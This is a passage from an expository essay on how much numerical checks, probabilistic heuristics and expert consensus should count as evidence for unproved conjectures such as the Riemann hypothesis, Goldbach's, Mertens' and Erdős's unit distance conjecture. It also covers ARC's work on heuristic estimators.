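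Harold Jeffreys, building on work with Dorothy Wrinch, fixed this last defect by giving a law without exceptions a positive prior of its own. If that prior is one half and the other half is spread over all success rates as before, the odds in favor of the law after n successes are n + 1 to 1. The revised rule is far too confident. One famous claim about primes holds for every number up to 10^19 but is false, and after those cases the rule would have given it odds of about 10^19 to 1.

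Both versions assume that the tested cases represent the rest, as draws from a well-mixed urn would. But a computer tests numbers in order of size, and a property that holds for 19-digit numbers may fail for 300-digit ones. Neighbouring cases also tend to pass or fail together, so a billion of them may provide much less evidence than a billion independent cases would.

A very large likelihood ratio that Franklin cites depends on the same assumption. Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers studied the claim that each of the ten digits appears equally often in π. They calculated that the first 100 million digits are 1.86 × 10^30 times more probable if the claim is true than if the digits behave like rolls of a single loaded die. This is strong evidence against a constant bias, but it is not evidence against the digits starting to behave differently after 10^100 places.

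### Small numbers as a biased sample

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that the tested cases in number theory are always a biased sample, because every number that anyone can calculate with is tiny compared with numbers in general. It is therefore doubtful that they could make a claim about all numbers highly probable.

Franklin accepts that the sample is biased but gives two reasons not to dismiss the evidence. Baker's objection does not touch modest conclusions, such as that the next number tested will pass or that the second million digits of π will look as patternless as the first. And people reason from biased samples in other subjects without the reasoning becoming worthless. Someone who had seen only white swans in Europe had some reason to think that all swans were white. (Australia turned out to have black ones, so Franklin's example also shows how such reasoning goes wrong.)

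The disagreement is largely about b. If a counterexample would almost certainly be enormous, b is close to zero and Baker is right about the universal claim. If a counterexample could well be small, b is substantial and the test matters. A prior spread evenly over the logarithm of the counterexample's size falls between these positions, because it gives every factor of ten the same weight, including those already tested.

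Franklin concedes that inductive evidence is weaker in mathematics than elsewhere, because a generalisation may fail for a reason that applies only to huge numbers. He adds that the reason a claim is false can also explain why the evidence for it looked so good. Number theory has three well-studied examples.

### Primes and the logarithmic integral

The logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates π(x), the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and li(x) overestimates this by about 130. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that the estimate always seemed too high. It is too high at every x up to 10^19, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, which cites calculations by Jan Büthe.

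J. E. Littlewood nevertheless proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. His proof did not show where this first happens. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that it happens below 10^(10^(10^34)). Herman te Riele later lowered the bound to 6.69 × 10^370, according to Ivić's *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*. More recent work has found a crossing near 1.4 × 10^316, so the first crossing lies between 10^19 and roughly that number.

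The difference between li(x) and π(x) has a steady part and a fluctuating part. The steady part exists because li(x) in effect counts the square of each prime as half a prime, which makes the estimate too high by roughly √x/log x. (Logarithms here and below are natural.) At x = one million, the steady part accounts for about 89 of the total difference of 130. The fluctuating part is a sum of infinitely many waves, one for each zero of the Riemann zeta function above the real axis. The largest wave is about 0.14 times the steady part. Even if the waves from the 20 lowest zeros all peaked together, they would not quite cancel the steady part.

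Each wave repeats at equal intervals of log x. The slowest completes only about five cycles for every factor of ten, and so fewer than 100 between 1 and 10^19. A table with 10^19 entries thus contains rather little independent evidence about whether enough waves will ever line up. This is also a good reason to spread the prior for such a claim over log x.

Littlewood proved that the waves do line up. The difference, divided by √x/log x, is at least a fixed multiple of log log log x in size infinitely often in each direction. This triple logarithm grows without limit, so the waves must eventually outweigh the steady part, but it grows very slowly, from 1.33 at 10^19 to 1.89 at 1.4 × 10^316. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994 that, even in the long run, π(x) is ahead for only about 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. They assumed the Riemann hypothesis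 and that the heights of the zeros have no simple arithmetical relations.

### Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture

In 1919 Pólya proposed a conjecture that passed a great many tests before failing. It states that, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers up to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The number 12, for instance, is 2 × 2 × 3 and has three.

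George Pólya conjectured that for every n greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. C. B. Haselgrove disproved this in 1958 without finding a specific counterexample, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest is n = 906,150,257. Testing every n up to 900 million would have turned up no exception, but most of the 300,000 or so values after the first counterexample are also counterexamples.

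The mechanism is again a steady bias with waves added to it. Among the numbers up to x, those with an odd number of prime factors lead by about 0.68√x on average, which is about 20,600 near 906 million. The waves must exceed this bias for numbers with an even number of prime factors to take the lead, and in this region that lead reaches at most 829.

Franz Mertens proposed a related conjecture in 1897 on the basis of numerical evidence. It concerns a total taken over the whole numbers from 1 to x, excluding those divisible by the square of a prime. Each number with an even number of prime factors adds 1 to the total, and each with an odd number subtracts 1. The conjecture states that the absolute value of the total is less than √x for every x above 1.

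Here the waves have no large steady part to overcome, but a counterexample requires them to add up to √x, and their peaks grow very slowly. The total reaches 0.571√x near x = 7.8 billion. The largest ratio anyone has found is only 0.586, at an x more than a billion times larger, near 1.16 × 10^19. Andrew Odlyzko and te Riele nevertheless disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that the total must exceed 1.06√x somewhere.

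The Mertens conjecture is false, but nobody has found a specific counterexample. Greg Hurst's 2016 calculations ruled out any below 10^16, and Seungki Kim and Phong Nguyen showed in 2024 that there is one below e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with about 8.5 × 10^18 digits. A prior that gave no probability to counterexamples above 10^1000 could have left out all of them.

In hindsight, the margins were a warning that a tester who recorded only that every case had passed would have missed. When li(x) − π(x) is divided by √x/log x, it fluctuates around a constant, with no sign that the claim is becoming safer as x grows. The Mertens ratio stayed well below 1 but slowly rose.

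### The Riemann hypothesis

Each of these three claims would have implied the Riemann hypothesis if it had been true. The hypothesis is weaker than all of them, and the numerical evidence supports it. It states that the zeta function's infinitely many *non-trivial zeros*, which are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, all have real part exactly ½. The zeros would then lie on a vertical line, and one could list them by height.

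To test the zeros up to a given height, mathematicians compare two counts. A real-valued function of the height, Z(t), changes sign at zeros on the line, so a computer can count those zeros by counting sign changes. A separate formula gives the total number of zeros up to that height, on the line or off it. If the counts agree, all the zeros up to that height are on the line. By this or other methods, J. P. Gram had checked 15 zeros by 1903, E. C. Titchmarsh 1,041 by the mid-1930s, and a team including te Riele 1.5 billion by 1986. In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10^12* (2020), Platt and Trudgian checked the lowest 12,363,153,437,138. They used interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors, because it was unclear how some earlier computations had controlled those errors.

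In the 1970s, Don Zagier doubted that the first few million zeros were evidence at all. According to Marcus du Sautoy's *The Music of the Primes* (2003), he was thinking of a graph that would have to cross a certain line if the hypothesis were false. Over the first few million zeros, the graph stays so far from the line that a counterexample there was hardly possible. But Zagier estimated that by about 300 million zeros, the graph would have come close to the line so often that it should have crossed unless something was preventing it. In effect, he set b near zero for the first few million zeros and close to 1 for the first 300 million.

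Zagier bet Enrico Bombieri two bottles of Bordeaux that the Riemann hypothesis would fail. He gave Bombieri the wine in the 1980s, after Jan van de Lune and te Riele had checked 300 million zeros without finding an exception. By du Sautoy's account, Zagier came to believe the hypothesis.

*Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (Farmer, 2022) relates Odlyzko's warning that even much longer computations might be misleading. The warning concerns S(t), the difference between the number of zeros up to height t and a smooth estimate of that number. Odlyzko expected the zeta function's true behavior to appear only at heights where S(t) is routinely above 100. The largest value of S(t) that Farmer cites is 3.345.

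The typical size of S(t) is about √(½ log log t)/π, which is 0.41 at the end of Platt and Trudgian's range and 0.47 at a height of 10^33. It would reach 100 only at a height of around e^(e^197,000). On Odlyzko's view, b was still small after trillions of zeros, whereas by Zagier's estimate it was large after 300 million, so the same record could justify very different credences.

Ivić gave several reasons to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. One, long known to specialists, is that the graph of Z(t) sometimes barely crosses zero before turning back. If it ever turned back before crossing zero, outside a small initial range of t, the hypothesis would be false. Odlyzko had found 1,976 places in one block of zeros where the graph was less than 0.0005 from the axis midway between neighbouring zeros.

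Ivić's other familiar reason for doubting the Riemann hypothesis is a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed. It has a symmetry like the zeta function's and infinitely many zeros on the critical line, but it also has zeros off the line, including one at a height of only about 85.7. Ivić thought this was most likely because the function has no *Euler product*, the formula that writes the zeta function as a product over the primes. That difference makes the function a weak analogy for the zeta function, though Ivić also argued that the influence of the Euler product might not extend as far as the critical line.

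Blanc (2017), in *A new reason for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, argued that counterexamples were plausible near unusually large peaks of the zeta function. Farmer's reply is a version of Baker's objection. At heights computers can reach, the largest peaks occur in wide gaps between neighbouring zeros, which suggests that a peak might push zeros off the line. But Farmer argues that at much greater heights the largest peaks come from gradual changes in the density of zeros over long stretches. People who expected a counterexample near a wide gap were therefore also relying on a biased sample.

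Farmer did not claim to show that the Riemann hypothesis was true. According to Franklin, mathematicians' confidence in it came mainly from its connections with other results, not from the number of zeros checked. André Weil had proved the corresponding statement for certain other zeta functions, and in the 1970s mathematicians proved his conjectures for a more general class. The mathematician Harold Edwards considered these results among the best reasons to believe the hypothesis. Unlike the function of Davenport and Heilbronn, Weil's zeta functions have Euler products.

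Alpöge's proof of November 2026, which he found with Claude, settled the question. It derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for one of Weil's cases, so the analogy was a guide to the proof as well as the answer. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a family of related functions.

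Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six proof-checking kernels accepted it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, two of the checkers that accepted the original come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This is their answer to the worry that such a proof might exploit a flaw in Lean's own logic.

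Even if the Riemann hypothesis is true, that does not show that the tested zeros were strong evidence for it. They would all lie on the critical line even if the first zero off it were at a height of 10^100.

Checking a finite range of zeros can also prove a theorem about a finite range of primes. Johnston (2021), *Improving bounds on prime counting functions by partial verification of the Riemann hypothesis*, used Platt and Trudgian's computation to prove that π(x) and li(x) differ by less than √x log x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 to 1.101 × 10^26. Lowell Schoenfeld had shown in 1976 that the Riemann hypothesis implies this bound with no upper limit on x. At x = 1,000,000, the bound is about 550 and the actual difference is about 130.

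### Goldbach's conjecture

*GoldbachGPU* (2026) reports that the tested range for Goldbach's conjecture has grown from 10^4 in the nineteenth century to 4 × 10^18. With the prior that stops at 10^100, a credence that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.51 after checking up to 10^4 and to 0.55 after checking up to 4 × 10^18. The conjecture was still unproved in early December 2026.

A Lean file that appeared to prove Goldbach's conjecture would need careful reading. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of the conjecture, and six kernels accepted its proof. This version replaces an equation with a subtraction that returns zero whenever the true result would be negative, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards.

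Tested cases have helped to prove a weaker statement, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) proves it for all odd numbers above 10^27. Helfgott and David Platt covered the smaller ones in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30* (2013) by building a list of primes with gaps no larger than 4 × 10^18. Subtracting a suitable prime on the list from an odd number leaves an even number that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had already shown to be the sum of two primes.

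According to 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved another consequence of the conjecture in September 2026, and Lean verified the proof. The result is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes qualify, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). By Pólya's pattern this supports Goldbach's conjecture, but only slightly, because so many numbers qualify that we would expect the result even if the conjecture were false. Alexander Mangerel had also proved it earlier for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

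The margin by which even numbers satisfy Goldbach's conjecture is much better evidence for it than the number of cases checked. Llorente-Saguer's program takes an even number, subtracts small primes in turn, and stops when the remainder is also prime. In samples of a million consecutive even numbers, it needed 14.1 tries on average just above 10^11 and 15.4 just above 10^12. Every even number from 4 to 10^13 is the sum of two primes, the smaller of which is at most 3,917.

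An even number near 10^12 has about 19 billion primes below half its value. It would be a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture only if subtracting each of those primes from it left a composite number. When the even number is ten times larger, there are almost ten times as many primes to try, but the average number of tries needed to find one that leaves a prime hardly changes. A counterexample would therefore be most likely among the small numbers that computers have already tested.

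## What probabilistic arguments add

Goldbach's conjecture looks very unlikely to fail for large even numbers, because so many pairs of primes could sum to each one. A *heuristic argument* estimates how many counterexamples to expect by treating fully determined quantities as if they were random, and often as if they were independent.

Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, illustrates what such a probability means. He took five digits of 2^1200, starting at the 201st, added the number they form to 1,000,000, and asked whether the result was prime. About 7% of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, and his recipe had no apparent bias for or against primes, so a credence of 0.07 was reasonable until he did the calculation. (The result, 1,006,441, is prime.) If he had used the last five digits, the result would have been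 even, so the credence should have been zero. The 7% is roughly how often recipes of this kind produce a prime, and a reasoner should drop it on learning why a particular recipe would do so more or less often.

### Expected exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture

In 1936 Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that contains each whole number n above 2 with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. The real primes near n have about this density. If a statement is almost certain to hold for this random set, that is a reason to expect it to hold for the primes.

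About N/2 pairs of whole numbers add up to an even number N. In the model, the probability that both numbers in a pair are prime is at least 1/(log N)², so the expected number of prime pairs, E, is at least N/(2(log N)²). If the pairs are independent, the probability that N is not the sum of two primes is about e^(−E).

| Even number N | Expected pairs of primes (at least) | Chance of no pair (at most) |
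|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 59 | 3 × 10^-26 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,620 | about 10^-1138 |
| 4 × 10^18 | 1.09 × 10^15 | about 10^(−4.7 × 10^14) |

The expected number of exceptions is the sum of these chances over every untested even number. Beyond 4 × 10^18, the chances shrink so fast that the infinite sum is only about 1,900 times its first term. The sum is still roughly 10^(−4.7 × 10^14), which has more than 470 trillion zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

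If the expected number of counterexamples is λ, the model gives the conjecture a probability of about e^(−λ), which here is practically 1. An AI should not adopt that figure as its credence, because the primes are not a random set. Let m be the probability that the model is a sound guide to the question, and r the right credence if it isn't. Then:

credence = m × e^(−λ) + (1 − m) × r

With m = 0.99 and r = 0.5, the credence is 0.995. A smaller λ cannot raise it further, because all the remaining doubt is about the model. Testing more cases is useful mainly as a check on the model. Under the model, the expected number of exceptions above 1,000 is only about 0.002, so testing larger numbers hardly changes e^(−λ).

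By the same calculation, Cramér's original version wrongly predicts that every large odd number is also the sum of two primes in many ways. If two primes have an odd sum, one of them must be 2, the only even prime, so an odd number has at most one such pair, and 11 has none. The usual remedy is to allow for divisibility by small primes and treat only the rest as random. In *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, Barak recommends that any reasoner with limited computing power extract the structure it can detect and model the remainder as random, even though the remainder is fully determined.

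If N is not a multiple of 3, then N − p is a multiple of 3 for about half of all primes p. If N is a multiple of 3, this happens only when p is 3, so multiples of 3 should have about twice as many pairs of primes that add up to them. Such corrections for all the small primes raise the expected count by at least 32% for every even number. For one million, the corrected model predicts about 5,400 pairs, and the true count is 5,402.

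This accuracy leaves Gowers with virtually no doubt about Goldbach's conjecture. The model also makes precise predictions about many other questions, such as how many pairs of primes differ by 2, so it has had many chances to fail. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes strays from its expected value by little more than a random set's would, so Alpöge's proof confirmed another prediction. In October 2026 OpenAI had already ruled out the existence of Landau–Siegel zeros, which, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, would have badly disrupted the expected behaviour of the primes. Both results justify a higher m.

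### How the exponent decides Fermat's equation

Fermat's Last Theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) work out what a heuristic argument would have predicted. For each a, there are a choices of b no larger than a, and a^n + b^n lies between a^n and 2a^n. Near a^n, only about one number in n × a^(n−1) is an nth power. The expected number of solutions for each a is therefore roughly a constant divided by a^(n−2), and the sum over all a is finite only if n is at least 4.

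| Exponent n | The sum behaves like | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + …, infinite | 100% |
| 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, infinite | 100% |
| 4 | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, finite | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …, finite | 0.14% |
| 6 and above, together | finite | 0.005% |

Christiano and colleagues then revise their 2.8% estimate for fourth powers as they take more facts into account. The smallest case that contributes to it is a = 6, and checking that case by hand gives no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution, so only candidates without a common factor count as separate chances, and the estimate falls to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%. Fourth powers also leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which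 raises it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases brings the chance that there is no solution to 99.99%.

The probabilistic argument is right for squares, which have solutions such as 3² + 4² = 5², and for every exponent from 4 upwards, but it is wrong for cubes. It predicts infinitely many solutions in cubes, though only about three with numbers up to a million, so even if the argument were sound, a search that far would find nothing about 5% of the time (e^−3). But a formula turns any solution in cubes into a larger one, and mathematicians can show that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

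It is a mistake to treat solutions as independent when they come in families. If there is a 1% chance that a family of 1,000 solutions exists and no other solution is possible, the expected number of solutions is 10, but the chance that there are none is 99%. Assuming independence would put that chance at e^(−10), or about 0.00005.

### Euler's sum-of-powers conjecture

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power. For cubes this is Fermat's claim, and for fourth powers it means that a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4 has no solution in positive integers. With n − 1 powers on the left, the expected number of solutions grows like the logarithm of the largest number allowed, whatever n is. Because the logarithm grows slowly but without limit, the argument predicts infinitely many but very rare counterexamples.

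Cubes have the structure that rules solutions out, but nothing comparable protects higher powers in general. Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found a counterexample for fifth powers in 1966. In 1988 Noam Elkies found one for fourth powers, using the geometry of the equation to guide the search. Roger Frye then found the smallest:

95,800^4 + 217,519^4 + 414,560^4 = 422,481^4

Estimating the expected number of solutions also gives an AI a prior for the size of the first counterexample, which it lacks if it knows only that many cases have passed. For fourth powers, a crude calculation gives about 0.1 × log D expected solutions with d up to D, or 1.2 for D = 200,000. If no hidden structure interferes, a search that far has about a 0.71 chance of finding a counterexample. If an AI had given a 0.1 chance to some structure that made Euler right about fourth powers, finding nothing up to 200,000 should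 have raised that chance only to about 0.28.

### Short intervals and other known structure

Cramér's model also fails for short intervals. It predicts that an interval of length (log x)³ near x contains about (log x)² primes, with a percentage error that shrinks towards zero as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that this error does not shrink to zero for the actual primes. Arbitrarily far out, some intervals of this length contain more primes than predicted by at least a fixed percentage, and others contain fewer by at least a fixed percentage. The same is true for any other power of log x above the first.

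Divisibility by small primes causes this unevenness. Among the ten numbers just after any multiple of 30, only the first and seventh are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The next ten include four such numbers, in positions 11, 13, 17 and 19, so they contain about twice as many primes on average. Maier replaced 30 with the product of all the primes up to a limit that grows with x, and showed that some unevenness always remains.

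Maier's theorem should lower m for questions about short intervals, such as how large the gap between neighbouring primes can be. According to Christiano and colleagues, mathematicians usually consider the model applicable only to "global" questions. Goldbach's conjecture is a global question because the pairs of primes that could sum to N are spread over the whole range up to N. Even if the expected number of pairs were wrong by half, the chance of an exception beyond 4 × 10^18 would be negligible.

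An AI that learns of a structure its estimate ignored should recalculate each probability given that structure, treat what remains as independent, and add the probabilities again. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, and so twice as likely to be prime as a random integer of its size. With similar adjustments for larger primes, the expected number of twin primes up to a given limit rises by about 30%, and the expected total over all primes remains infinite. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the same method reduces the expected total from infinity to one, the pair 2 and 3. If the AI only suspects a structure, it should average the estimates with and without it, weighted by its credence that the structure exists.

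### A program that weighs heuristic arguments

Mathematicians use judgement to decide which corrections to make. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked whether a program could make these decisions. They start from the *presumption of independence*: a reasoner who knows nothing about how two events are related should estimate the chance of both by multiplying their separate chances, and revise the estimate if a connection turns up. ARC hopes to use similar arguments to predict rare failures of AI systems.

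Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator* that takes a statement and a set of heuristic arguments. Unlike a proof checker, it would always return a probability, even if the set is empty. Suppose one argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when ten intermediate values are all 1, and each value is 1 for half of all inputs. With no known connection between the values, the estimator should return 2^-10, or about 0.001. If a second argument shows that two of the values almost always agree, the estimate should double.

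A valid argument can make an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with both values equally likely, so the best initial guess for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 should raise the guess to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the old guess was closer. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator, so an AI should ask how the arguments it receives were selected.

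Christiano and colleagues list six properties that an estimator should have. For example, its estimates should add up consistently, and it should respect proofs and ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments. They knew of no program that had all six. The simplest candidate treats every gate in a circuit as independent. In their three-input example, two gates share an input, so this candidate gives a probability of 0.47 when the true value is 0.25. Another candidate tracks correlations but sometimes returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

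To find out how widely such arguments apply, they sampled from 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that an expert could do so for more than 90%. Cramér's model was enough for about 30%, and counts like the one for Fermat's equation were enough for about 6%. The method helps much less with problems about the best arrangement of objects, such as Erdős's since-refuted unit distance conjecture, because the best arrangement may look nothing like a random one.

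The 75% figure measures how often probabilistic arguments are available, but an AI also needs to know how often they support false conjectures. If 80% of true conjectures had a convincing argument and only 10% of false ones did, finding one would multiply the odds that a conjecture is true by eight. If 40% of false ones did, finding one would only double the odds. Christiano and colleagues warn that they could not assess how often someone could build a spurious argument for a wrong conclusion.

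### Gowers on coincidences and reasons

Gowers proposes a general reason to trust independence assumptions. Under his *no-coincidence principle*, anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence happens for a reason. He argues that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging whether reasons for or against it are likely to exist.

He argues that π is *normal*, meaning that every string of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. If some digits were too common, there would have to be a reason, and almost any reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits, yet trillions of digits show none. Goldbach's conjecture could fail beyond the tested range only if some even number lacked all of the more than 10^15 pairs of primes expected to sum to it, and nobody knows of any reason why one would.

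Gowers acknowledges that the reason for a pattern can be hard to see. The number e^(π√163) lies within 10^-12 of a whole number, which would be an extraordinary coincidence without an explanation. The explanation is that it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus extremely small terms. Someone who saw twelve 9s after the decimal point and concluded that it was a whole number would have been right to look for a reason, but the reason only makes the number very close to whole. Gowers considers it safer to believe that π is normal, because the pattern in e^(π√163) lasts for a long time and then stops, whereas a bias in π would have to start only after trillions of digits.

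The Mertens conjecture, which passed every numerical check but turned out to be false, is a good test of this account. If the +1s and −1s in its running total were independent coin flips, the total would have a probability of about 0.2 of exceeding the conjectured limit of √x at any given large x. The coin-flip model therefore correctly predicts that the conjecture is false, but it also predicts an early failure, which did not occur.

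The no-coincidence principle implies that such a long run of successes has a reason. Here the reason is that the waves in the total rarely peak together, which still allows the total to exceed √x eventually. The principle was correct, but anyone who assumed that only the conjecture's truth could explain its success would have been misled. Gowers's second step, from the reasons one can imagine to all the reasons there are, is therefore the weaker one. A long run of successes is better evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, because exceptions to it become less likely as the numbers grow.

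### DeDeo's reply

In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) questions what counts as a reason. If Goldbach's conjecture failed at a 1,000-digit number, one could prove the failure by subtracting every smaller prime from that number and showing that the remainder was never prime. The proof would take more than 10^995 steps, and nobody would consider it a good reason for the failure. DeDeo therefore proposes a weaker principle, that every apparently outrageous coincidence has a reasonably short proof.

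Even this seems too optimistic to him, because if a standard but unproved assumption in complexity theory holds, a great many true statements of propositional logic have no short proof. Perhaps mathematicians mostly encounter the truths that do have one, or perhaps a statement can have good reasons without a short proof. The principle may also be false in general, and mathematicians may rarely notice because relying on it leads them away from the exceptions.

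The result about propositional logic is a weaker objection to Gowers's principle than it looks, because it concerns all statements of a given length. Nobody would conjecture most of these, and Gowers restricts his principle to natural statements. DeDeo's apparent counterexample, the point where π(x) first overtakes li(x), is also unconvincing. He says that mathematicians have found neither the number nor the reason for it, and cites an upper bound of e^(e^(e^79)). But mathematicians have a far smaller upper bound, and the oscillations produced by the zeta function's zeros explain why the crossing comes so late.

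DeDeo suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might have good reasons to believe it but no efficient proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the first proof was probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. A far shorter version followed within days, so the length of a first proof is weak evidence of how short a proof can be.

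### The no-coincidence conjecture and the state of the programme

A reason may also be weaker than a proof, which is the idea behind Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns *reversible* circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. It would be a coincidence if no input ending in n zeros produced an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. The expected number of successes is 1,024, so the chance of none is about e^(−1,024), or 10^-445.

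Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones. ARC conjectures that some fast program accepts a short explanation for every circuit with the property, but accepts no explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If the 99% were 100%, the explanations would amount to proofs, and the conjecture would imply that every unsatisfiable list of clauses has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most complexity theorists doubt. ARC allows a few mistakes, so it does not have to assume, as DeDeo does, that a good reason must be a short proof.

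The conjecture does not cover ordinary coincidences. ARC's Jacob Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance, about ten should happen for no particular reason. An AI that searches many mathematical patterns should likewise expect to find some striking ones by chance.

ARC expects that its conjecture, if true, is probably undecidable from the usual axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks have the kind of explanation it is looking for, and change its research direction.

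By 2026 the programme had made progress on random systems. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random weights, without running it on sample inputs. In both theory and experiments, the method was substantially more efficient for wide networks than averaging over random inputs.

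Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, just as whole-number equations can have structure that random numbers lack. The programme has achieved much less with trained networks than with random ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that ARC's researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". So an AI using a heuristic argument about a conjecture must still choose the corrections itself and judge how likely it is that an important one is missing.

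## What expert agreement is worth, and when it was wrong

An AI that cannot tell whether a heuristic argument leaves out something important can ask what mathematicians believe. Most believed the Riemann hypothesis, which is true, but most specialists also believed a conjecture of Erdős about equal distances, which OpenAI refuted in May 2026. How much such agreement should change the AI's credence depends on where the agreement comes from.

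### Shared arguments, shared failures and a habit

Erdős's 1946 *unit distance conjecture* states that n points in a plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains comments by nine mathematicians on the problem and its refutation. Their comments show what the earlier expert agreement consisted of.

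Some of the agreement came from a widely shared argument. Gowers, one of the nine, had thought the unit distance conjecture very likely to be true. It implies another conjecture of Erdős, about how many different distances n points must form, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had essentially proved. By Pólya's pattern, a confirmed consequence supports a conjecture. But if mathematicians would have given the consequence a probability of 0.9 even if the unit distance conjecture were false, the likelihood ratio is only 1/0.9, about 1.1.

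Experts also agreed because nobody had found an arrangement of points that clearly beat Erdős's original one. According to Alon, probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Bloom suspects that the lack of a better arrangement strengthened Erdős's belief over the decades.

The failure to disprove the conjecture was weaker evidence than it looked, because mathematicians tend to try to prove conjectures rather than disprove them. Bloom thinks most of the effort went into proofs. Gowers had worked on the problem a little and never thought to try disproving it. So b, the chance of disproof if the conjecture is false, was probably small despite the attention the problem received.

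### A hundred experts with the same evidence

Suppose all the evidence about a claim is in the published literature. This evidence favours the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each expert forms an opinion by reading it, with an independent one in ten chance of misjudging which way it points. If the claim is true, an expert believes it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it is false, the probability is 0.26. Learning that one expert believes the claim gives a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.74.

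If the experts each had separate evidence of this quality, their likelihood ratios would multiply. When they share the same evidence, the probability that n of them all believe the claim is:

if the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.9^n + 0.2 × 0.1^n

if the claim is false: 0.2 × 0.9^n + 0.8 × 0.1^n

As n grows, the terms with 0.1^n become negligible and the ratio approaches 0.8/0.2 = 4. More experts help establish which answer the evidence favors, but they cannot make that evidence stronger.

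| Experts, all of whom believe the claim | Credence if each has separate evidence | Credence if they share the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.99997 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 − 10^-45 | 0.80 |

An AI that has read the same evidence as the experts and judged it correctly should not change its credence when it learns their opinions, because given that evidence, those opinions are equally probable whether the claim is true or false. If the AI has already accounted for failed attempts through a and b, raising its credence again because those failures impressed the experts counts them twice.

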